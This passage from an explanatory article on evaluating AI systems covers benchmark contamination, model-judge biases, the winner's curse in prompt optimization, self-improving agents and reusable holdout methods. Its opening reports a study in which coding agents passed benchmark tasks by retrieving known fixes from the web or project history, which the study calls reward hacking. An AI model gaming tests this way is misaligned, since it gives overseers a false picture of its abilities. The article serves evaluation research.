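An agent can also pass a sound test without solving the task. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the answer may be on the web or in the project's stored history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, examined how often agents found it there. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks without seeing which had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

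Jain then removed the projects' history and blocked internet access, except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drop for Opus equals about a quarter of the tasks it had passed with a retrieved fix, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

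Sealing the environment also changed the gaps between models. These are scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 74.2% |

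The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 shrank from about 15 points to 6. Composer 2.5 went from nearly 4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 to almost 3 points behind, although gaps of that size could partly be noise. Retrieved fixes may also explain some of the passes on broken tasks, because a copy of the original fix passes even an overly strict test written for that fix.

The shop could have the same problem. If the test items are old tickets and the assistant can search the ticket archive, it may find how a human colleague resolved the same complaint. A new prompt that encourages more searching would then raise the score without helping new customers. The team can prevent this by hiding all records created after the customer sent the request.

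### Biases of model judges

Teams use model judges either to grade each reply separately or to choose the better of two.

The order of two replies used to strongly influence which one a model judge preferred. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the replies and measured the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five from 2026. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes the remaining bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

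Other biases persist in the 2026 judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better reply in an emotional tone or padded it, these judges too often chose the worse reply. The effect of tone is uncertain, because the rewriting may also have made the replies less clear. But a bias against emotional tone would matter to a support team, whose new prompt may well make the assistant sound more sympathetic.

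Findings on whether judges prefer longer replies vary with the judge and the method. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between two replies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The correlation can be near zero even if a judge penalises padding, because longer replies are sometimes better. A team whose change affects reply length therefore needs to check how its own judge responds to length.

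A judge may also favour its own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this in judges that handle both images and text, but *Judging the Judges* found no consistent preference for a judge's own model family. If the shop switches its assistant to the model that also grades it, adding a second judge from another company is a sensible precaution.

Consistency and agreement with people are incomplete checks. Norman and colleagues found two judges that nearly always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured replies in one position. They also recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

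κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders choose between two equally common verdicts, they would agree half the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for judges with 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench, probably because their agreement figure leaves out ties while their kappa includes them. Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge's errors favour one version over the other.

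### How a judge can create a false gain

Let θ be the true share of good replies, q₁ the share of good replies that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge reports a pass rate of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If each of the judge's two error rates is the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, where q₀ is the share of bad replies the judge fails and q₁ is the share of good replies it passes. A judge that fails 80% of bad replies and passes 90% of good ones has a J of 0.7, so a true gain of 3 points appears as 2.1 points.

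Unequal error rates can create a gain from nothing. Suppose both of the shop's prompts really produce good replies 70% of the time, but the new prompt makes bad replies sound more confident. The judge passes 90% of good replies from either prompt. It passes 20% of the old prompt's bad replies and 30% of the new one's. Then

old prompt: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%

new prompt: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72%

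The judge reports a 3-point gain where there is none, and more items or runs would not remove it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an even larger error in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. That judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means that it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A second judge made nearly the same mistake.

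### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people grade some of the replies too, a team can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose people grade 100 more replies from each of the shop's prompts and find 70 good and 30 bad replies in each batch. The judge passes 63 of the good replies in both batches, 6 of the old prompt's bad replies and 9 of the new one's. So q₁ is 0.9 for both, and q₀ is 0.8 for the old prompt and 0.7 for the new one. The corrected scores are

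old prompt: (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 70%

new prompt: (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 70%

The false gain disappears. But each version needs its own human labels. If the team used the old prompt's error rates for both to save effort, the new prompt's score would be 74.3%, and the false gain would grow from 3 points to 4.3. In Fiedler's biology example, sharing error rates changed an estimate from −12.7 points to −33.0.

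The correction is also imprecise. Its standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / J

where n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies that people labelled. For the shop, the standard error of the corrected gain is about 9 points. If people instead graded both prompts' replies to the same 100 requests and the team ignored the judge, it would be about 3.7 points.

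Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, even unlimited judge-graded items help only when its accuracy is above about 85%, or 87% if the true pass rate is 70%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

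Fiedler prefers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them. Applied to a gain, it is

corrected gain = human gain on labelled items + λ × ( judge's gain on all items − judge's gain on labelled items )

Suppose people grade both prompts' replies to a random 100 of the 400 requests and find a gain of 1 point. The judge's grades show a gain of 4 points on those 100 requests and 3 points on all 400. The method subtracts the judge's gain on the 100 from its gain on all 400, multiplies the difference by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the gain people found. It sets λ to minimise the error in the corrected gain, and λ approaches zero as the judge gets worse. For the shop's judge, λ would be about a third, so the corrected gain is 1 + (3 − 4)/3, or about 0.7 points.

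This protects the team from a bad judge but saves little human work. If the judge's errors on the two prompts are independent, the standard error falls only from 3.7 to about 3.4 points. Even with unlimited judge-graded requests, people would still have to grade about 920 requests instead of 1,200 to detect a 3-point gain. The saving is small because the judge can be wrong about either reply to each request.

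Lee and colleagues' formula still works if the share of good replies in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the test, which is common when a team reuses old labels. PPI++ needs labelled items that resemble the rest. A team comparing its own versions can ensure this by choosing the items to label at random from the test, so PPI++ is usually the better choice. However, in the biology example PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a gain of 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When the judge is as poor as it was there, people need to do more of the grading.

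### Building a set of test items

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. This is enough for early development, when changes often have large effects. With 50 items and the shop's usual level of disagreement between versions, a team could reliably detect a gain of about 15 points but not a gain of 3 points.

A test set made only of past failures favours any new version. A set of the 120 requests that the shop's old prompt failed would include all 34 of the new prompt's wins and none of its 22 losses.

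Anthropic distinguishes capability sets from regression sets. A capability set contains tasks the system often fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression set contains tasks the system already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the system passes nearly all of a capability set, those tasks can move to the regression set. A regression set needs to be broad, because a change to Claude Code's prompt once did harm that only a wider set of tests revealed.

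Both sets need cases where the system should act and cases where it should not. When Anthropic tested web search in its chat assistant, it included questions that called for a search and questions the model could answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have produced an assistant that searched for almost everything. The shop likewise needs requests where the system should refuse a refund, because otherwise a prompt that refunds everyone would get full marks.

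Two experts should be able to reach the same verdict on each item independently, and the team should have a sample solution that passes the grader. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. Anthropic also recommends grading the result instead of the exact steps, letting a model judge answer "Unknown", and using a separate judge for each quality being graded. Its staff regularly read transcripts to check whether failures were fair.

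A perfect score on a regression set is weak evidence that a system rarely fails, because a system that passes all 100 items once could still fail on about 3% of similar requests. A single failure is also weak evidence that a change did harm. If a system has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 items, it will fail at least one in 63% of runs. A team that blocks every release with a failure would often block harmless changes, so it should first rerun the failed items several times with both versions.

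## How choosing the best-scoring version overstates its gain

Teams usually try several new prompts, or have a program generate dozens, and keep the one with the best score. Suppose the shop's 73% prompt was the best of 16 the team tried on the same 400 requests.

If all 16 new prompts are exactly as good as the old one, their scores will still differ by chance. The measured gain of the highest-scoring one will therefore usually be positive, even though its true gain is zero.

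In practice the prompts differ in quality too, so picking the top scorer is still sensible. But because of the winner's curse, its score overestimates how well it will do on new requests. Companies that launch the best performers from many live experiments face the same bias.

### How large the bias is

Hu and Tang split each candidate's result into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + c + the candidate's own error

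The term c is an error that all the candidates share, because the team compares them with the same baseline on the same items. If the old prompt does unusually badly on these 400 requests, all 16 new prompts look better than they are. For the best-scoring of K candidates, the expected overstatement is

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × z + average of c

where σ = √(s² + e²) and h² = s² / (s² + e²). The other terms are:

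- s, the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains.
- e, the standard deviation of each candidate's own error. It equals √(u/n), where n is the number of items and u is half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates.
- z, the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

σ × z is how far the winner's measured gain exceeds the average candidate's. A fraction h² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. On items the team has not used before, c averages zero, so the last term drops out.

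In the shop's test, the difference between the new and old prompts had a per-item variance of 0.139. Part of that comes from the new prompt's errors and part from the old one's. In Hu and Tang's experiments, u was between 44% and 60% of the total, so 0.07 is a reasonable value for the shop. If the 16 prompts are equally good, s and h² are zero, and the expected overstatement is

√(0.07/400) × 1.77 = 2.3 points

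Chance alone would therefore account for most of the 3 points the team observed. The shared error, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, makes the result of any one test less predictable. With both errors included, the highest-scoring of 16 prompts that are only as good as the old one would score at least 3 points higher than it about a third of the time, compared with about 7% of the time for a single such prompt.

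If the prompts' true gains instead have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's measured gain will exceed the average candidate's by about 4.2 points. About 3 of those points are real and 1.3 come from luck. The overstatement is largest when the candidates are nearly alike, as minor rewordings of a good prompt often are.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Among equally good prompts scored on 400 items, the best of 4 would look 1.4 points better than it is, and the best of 100 would look 3.3 points better. The number of items matters more. With only 100 items, the best of 16 would look 4.7 points better than it is.

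The formula applies to the top scorer whether or not the team keeps it. Many teams and automatic optimizers keep a candidate only if it beats the current version. This rule adds more bias when most candidates are harmful. Suppose the shop tests a single prompt that is really 1.9 points worse than the old one, a difference of one standard error. The new prompt has about a 16% chance of scoring higher. When it does, it scores about 1 point higher on average, so the test overstates its gain by an average of about 2.9 points.

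### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested how well this theory describes automatic improvement of instructions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each starting with a one-sentence instruction. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on the same selection set each time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K.

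In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

The formula predicted the overstatement well on average. Hu and Tang estimated the average and spread of the true gains from separate pilot runs, and the noise from the candidates' own results on the selection set. They adjusted the formula for the rule that a candidate must beat the current version, and examined 72 instructions that the program had accepted in the first round. With 16 selection items, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 items, they were 3.2 points too high, and the formula predicted 3.8. Individual predictions were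 much less accurate. On Banking77, for example, the overstatement with 16 items was 12.9 points instead of the predicted 7.0, though this comes from only four accepted instructions.

With 16 items, the gains of instructions accepted later were overstated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the theory predicts for new items. This is probably because the current instruction had already been selected on the same items, so its score included some luck and a new candidate had to beat a score that was too high. In the formula, this makes the average of c negative. Hu and Tang call the effect lock-in and note that it could also make the program reject real improvements. The errors still accumulated over a run. With 16 items, the current instruction's inflation relative to the starting instruction's averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 after the tenth.

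Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, writing down their hypotheses beforehand. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds for each procedure. They used 600 new held-out items. They drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set would not also give the model more examples to learn from. The table shows the results of simply keeping whichever version scored better.

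| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were much less inflated when the selection set had 256 items than when it had 16. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 percentage points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

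A larger selection set made the reported score more accurate on every dataset, but it led to better instructions only on TREC. The real gains there were 10.5 and 6.4 points higher with 256 items than with 16. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, well within the noise, and on Banking77 there was little room for improvement with either set.

One-sentence instructions leave unusual room for improvement, while a product team usually starts from a prompt that someone has already worked on. Hu and Tang therefore repeated the procedure on the newer Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of the eight seeds after seeing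 the first results, so the significance tests here are only exploratory. The large gap with 16 items still suggests that a team refining a mature prompt on a small test can easily measure a large improvement where there is none.

### Prompt optimizers

Many teams use published programs to search for better prompts. GEPA uses a language model to reflect on failures and rewrite the prompt, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed collection of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with five seeds and scored the results on 600 held-out items. In the table, "reported" is the gain on the validation set, and "real" is the gain on the held-out items.

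| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA found about equally good prompts with either validation set. Both versions had the same budget of 1,000 scored answers, so the one with 16 validation items could try many more prompts, which apparently made up for choosing among them less accurately. MIPROv2, by contrast, chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A small validation set can therefore find a good prompt efficiently, but a team can't use the same set to measure how good that prompt is.

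Restarting GEPA from one of its own best prompts left little real improvement to find. With 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The overstatement is in the validation scores that a user sees when the program finishes. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't discredit them.

Other experiments with optimizers found smaller gaps. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports average gains of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items across 17 optimized prompts. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation items, nine also improved on the test items. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a 15.6-point gain on the selection set that became a 3.2-point loss on held-out questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining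 facts from several documents. Both of its GEPA runs on MATH also improved scores on held-out questions.

Such a gap can come partly from luck in choosing and partly from fitting the prompt to the validation items. An optimizer that reads the validation questions may write advice that helps only with those questions. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) separated the two causes using a Qwen3-4B model that edited its own prompt for six kinds of maths task. With ten validation items of each kind, the overstatement was 6.8 points when the model could read its failures on those items, and 4.6 when its feedback came from other items. Most of the overstatement therefore came from choosing among many prompts on a small set. With 40 items of each kind, the overstatement was about 1 point in both cases.

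### Checking the winner against chance

The formula needs estimates of several variances and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. A team that has kept every candidate's result on every item can instead estimate directly how much the best one would gain by chance. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) did this by redrawing the test items at random 4,000 times. For each redraw, they calculated every prompt's gain over the starting prompt and subtracted the gain it had shown on the real test, which left only noise. They then averaged the largest value from each redraw to estimate the gain that the best prompt would show if none were better than the starting one. Because all the prompts are scored on the same redrawn items, the calculation also includes the error they share.

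They applied it to 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people, such as religious or racial groups, and measured accuracy on whichever group the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the gain of about 2.7 points expected from chance alone when choosing the best of 36. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from chance (p = 0.014), so that improvement was probably real.

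The problem was worse for accuracy on the worst group, because each group contains only part of the test and noise can also change which group scores lowest. In all three of Marchenko and Somov's benchmarks, the best prompt's gain from chance was about three times as large in worst-group accuracy as in accuracy on the whole test. The shop would have the same problem if it chose prompts by their pass rate on the kind of request they handle worst.

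This check requires no new model calls, but the team has to include the prompts it discarded. If it tried 40 prompts and saved the results of only the best five, the estimate would be too low. A gain that exceeds chance may also depend on one model. Marchenko and Somov found four significant gains for the group that started out worst, but none held when they gave the same prompts to two other models.

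### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before replacing the current version. In their planned study, Hu and Tang compared three such rules with keeping whatever scored better:

- A one-sided McNemar test, which accepts a candidate only if its lead over the current version is significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
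- A Bayesian rule, which uses pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, then shrinks each measured gain accordingly.

None of these rules produced better final instructions than simple acceptance. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. The McNemar test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. With so few items, it rejected almost every change, including the large improvements available at the start.

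The rules had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new items. There, simple acceptance with 16 items lowered true accuracy by about half a point per decision, and the Bayesian rule avoided this loss. The benefit disappeared over whole runs that reused one selection set, perhaps because lock-in already made simple acceptance stricter. Drawing a new selection set every round didn't help in the one setting where they tried it. The program accepted twice as many changes, and its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3, though each figure comes from only three seeds. More formal methods include PACE, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a single change tested on new items, and SIREN, for reporting results after a search that reused its test items.

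*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) helps explain why strictness adds so little. Checking candidates on validation items before accepting them significantly improved the final prompt when the optimizer wrote five variants at a time (p = 0.0014), but not when it wrote one (p = 0.44). The benefit seems to come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and less from blocking bad ones.

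Stricter rules do protect users if a team releases every version it accepts. Hamm and Zhang scored each accepted prompt on 500 test items per task type. In 13 of the 30 runs without a separate check on each type, accuracy on at least one type fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some point. In one run, the first accepted edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% but lowered geometry accuracy from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed the drops.

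No such loss occurred in 30 runs that required the score on each kind of task to stay close to either its starting value or its best value so far. But these two stricter rules raised average accuracy by only 37 and 34 points, compared with 44 points under simple acceptance.

The fixed reference point matters because small losses can add up. If the shop compares each new prompt only with the current one and tolerates a 5-point loss on disputes, four releases in a row could lose 20 points without failing a check. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strong conflicts between task types, this kind of check allowed a loss of more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs. With a reference that never moved down, fewer than 1% of runs lost that much. Their runs with real language models were too short to show the difference.

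Requiring a minimum gain also made runs steadier once few improvements remained. When runs started from a strong prompt, average accuracy fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of the 10 runs with simple acceptance, but in none of the 10 that required a gain of at least one standard error. The final gains were nearly the same (3.7 and 3.4 points).

### Scoring the final version on unused items

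The simplest way to remove the bias from the reported gain is to measure the gain again on items not used in the search. This requires scoring only the first and last versions. Hu and Tang tried this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the real gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers to score | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
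| The same, shrunk using the formula | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Gain on 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Gain on 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Gain on 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

"Typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation. Scoring two instructions on 64 unused items took 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search. This rescoring removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, almost as much as the average real gain.

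Shrinking the selection-set gain removes most of the average bias and requires no further evaluation, but it is less reliable for any particular task. On TREC, it removed too much of the gain because the early gains were large and real. On the other two tasks, it removed too little because the error that all candidates share can't be estimated from the program's own records.

A set of 64 unused items is therefore enough to show when a 15-point gain is mostly luck, but not to confirm a 3-point gain. For the shop's two prompts, the standard error on 64 requests would be about 4.7 points. If the team scored the old prompt and the winner on 400 new requests, the standard error would be 1.9 points, the same as in the original comparison, and the estimate would be free of the winner's curse. Reliably detecting a true 3-point gain would still take about 1,200 requests.

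### Evidence from agents

Hu and Tang studied only changes to instructions, on short tasks with exact answers, using models with at most 27 billion parameters. They did not test agents or coding tasks. An agent's results usually vary more between attempts, which makes e larger, so the formula predicts a larger overstatement for agents if the candidates differ as much in true quality.

The few direct comparisons on agents all show that the scores used to choose a version can be misleading. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimizer chose a research agent's prompts using 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 out of 1. The gain was clear but smaller than on the validation tasks, and the paper attributes the difference to choosing prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge. In *VibeTraining-Bench*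 (2026), language models repeatedly tried to improve AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's system had the best validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scored 13.5% on the test set, compared with 22.4% for Kimi-K3's system.

Three audits from the summer of 2026 tested other reasons why an agent may only seem to have improved itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that repeatedly revise an agent's harness after reading records of its attempts. Because these programs give the agent many tries at the same tasks, the audit compared them with simply making five attempts using the original harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the benchmark's own tests available to pick out a successful attempt, five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks on average across three models, while attempts made during harness revision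 solved 79.0%. A single attempt succeeded 69.7% of the time with a revised harness and 67.6% with the original, so extra attempts explain most of the apparent improvement.

Wang and colleagues also revised the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision. With only 34 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real gain of several points. The choice of version may also have been little better than random, because with as much noise as in the shop's test, each candidate's own error on 10 tasks would be about 8 points.

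The same audit found large benefits in long games with unfamiliar rules, where the agent could adapt its harness to each game as it played. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. This shows that an agent can usefully adapt to its current task, but not that the revised harness would help on other games.

Selection can also mislead researchers when they count which problems a model has learned to solve. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3-8B model twice, with no training in between. The model made 128 attempts at each of 60 competition maths problems and never solved 25 of them. When the researchers repeated the test, it solved seven of those 25 at least once. A common measure would count these seven as new abilities. But the researchers had selected the 25 problems because the model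 failed them, so they included some that it could occasionally solve but had missed by chance.

Xu and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each trained model with the combined results of 11 tests of the original model, which totaled 1,408 attempts per problem. Among 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's answers significantly improved 8 to 11, while training on the model's own answers improved at most two. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, the model lost 106 that it had usually solved before under one form of self-training and 88 under another. Noise alone would produce about eight such losses. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run that lost 106.

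Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents that save lessons from earlier tasks and use them in later ones. They ran each method three times, and adding a memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. An increase is plausible, though, because a chance event in an early task can affect what the agent remembers for the rest of the run.

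The order of the tasks can change whether a method scores above or below its baseline. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, one memory method scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The standard order happens to put easier tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

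Some saved lessons came from lucky successes. When a map website failed to load, an agent estimated travel distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method and reused it in later tasks. Giving the program that writes the memories more information, including the grading rules and error messages from the websites, recovered about 31% of the loss in shuffled order. Even then, the agent did worse with its memory than without it.

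## Ways to keep a reused test set trustworthy

Each time a team uses a test set to make a decision, some information about that set passes into the next version, even if nobody on the team reads the test items. If the shop scores two prompts on its 400 requests and builds on the higher-scoring one, it also carries forward whatever part of that score came from chance.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a contestant in a machine-learning competition can learn from scores alone. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no items with hidden answers. The contestant submits 100 sets of random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority answer for each item. The kept sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance on average, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The majority answers would score about 61% on those items, compared with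 about 56% for the best single set of guesses, but only 50% on any other items. In general, the false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n items.

A team that merges the best-scoring parts of its old prompts unintentionally does something similar, usually with a weaker effect. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of candidates doesn't fully solve this, because that correction assumes the team chose all the candidates before seeing any scores.

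### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls what a team learns from its held-out items. The team also has an open set that it can use freely. For each version the team asks about, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the version's average score on both sets.
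2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, it returns the score on the open set. The team learns only that the held-out score is similar.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. As a result, changing any single held-out item would barely change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. This limits how closely the team can fit its versions to particular held-out items. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The team can ask about a huge number of versions, as long as few of them have open-set scores much higher than their true scores.

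In a simulation with 10,000 held-out examples and random labels, Dwork and colleagues selected 500 random attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training set and the held-out set. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the reused held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate.

The guarantee requires far more items than most teams have. For 100 versions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof gives about 5.5 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation used a threshold of 4 points and much less noise. Even those settings don't suit small sets. With 400 items in each set and pass rates near 70%, the two scores would differ by chance by more than 4 points about a fifth of the time, which would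 waste the budget. A higher threshold would avoid this but make the answers too imprecise to reveal a 3-point gain.

The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which reports only whether a version passes or fails a check. If few versions fail, there are few possible sequences of results, and so few different versions the team could have gone on to test. The method corrects for the number of these possible versions. For 100 checks with a 5-point tolerance, it needs about 1,840 test items for each failure it allows.

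### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt use similar reasoning for leaderboards. Their algorithm, the Ladder, displays a contestant's best score so far and changes it only when a new entry beats it by a set margin. Otherwise it displays the old score again, so the contestant doesn't learn how the losing entry did. With a 5-point margin, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries the contestant submits. The worst-case error is then proportional to

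( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, now affects the guarantee only through its logarithm. But with 400 items and 100 submissions, the theorem can guarantee only that the displayed score is within about 45 points of the true one. Guaranteeing that it is within 5 points takes about 280,000 items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant uses.

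These guarantees have to hold even against deliberate attacks, and ordinary use is usually much safer than that. Blum and Hardt also tested a practical version whose margin is one standard error of the paired difference. They attacked a simulated leaderboard of 4,000 items with random guesses. When the leaderboard displayed every score, as is usual, the scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle photo-rating competition, the two methods produced nearly the same rankings because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether an entry clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder in effect.

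A team can copy the practical version without adding test items, by having its test script print "no clear improvement" in place of any score that doesn't beat the previous best by the required margin. The script would still show the score for the shop's new prompt, which is 3 points ahead with a standard error of 1.9. Blum and Hardt describe this margin as a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

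### Testing each change by betting

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the team fixes the number of items in advance. If the team checks after every 20 items and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false-alarm rate will be far above 5%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the team checks the results.

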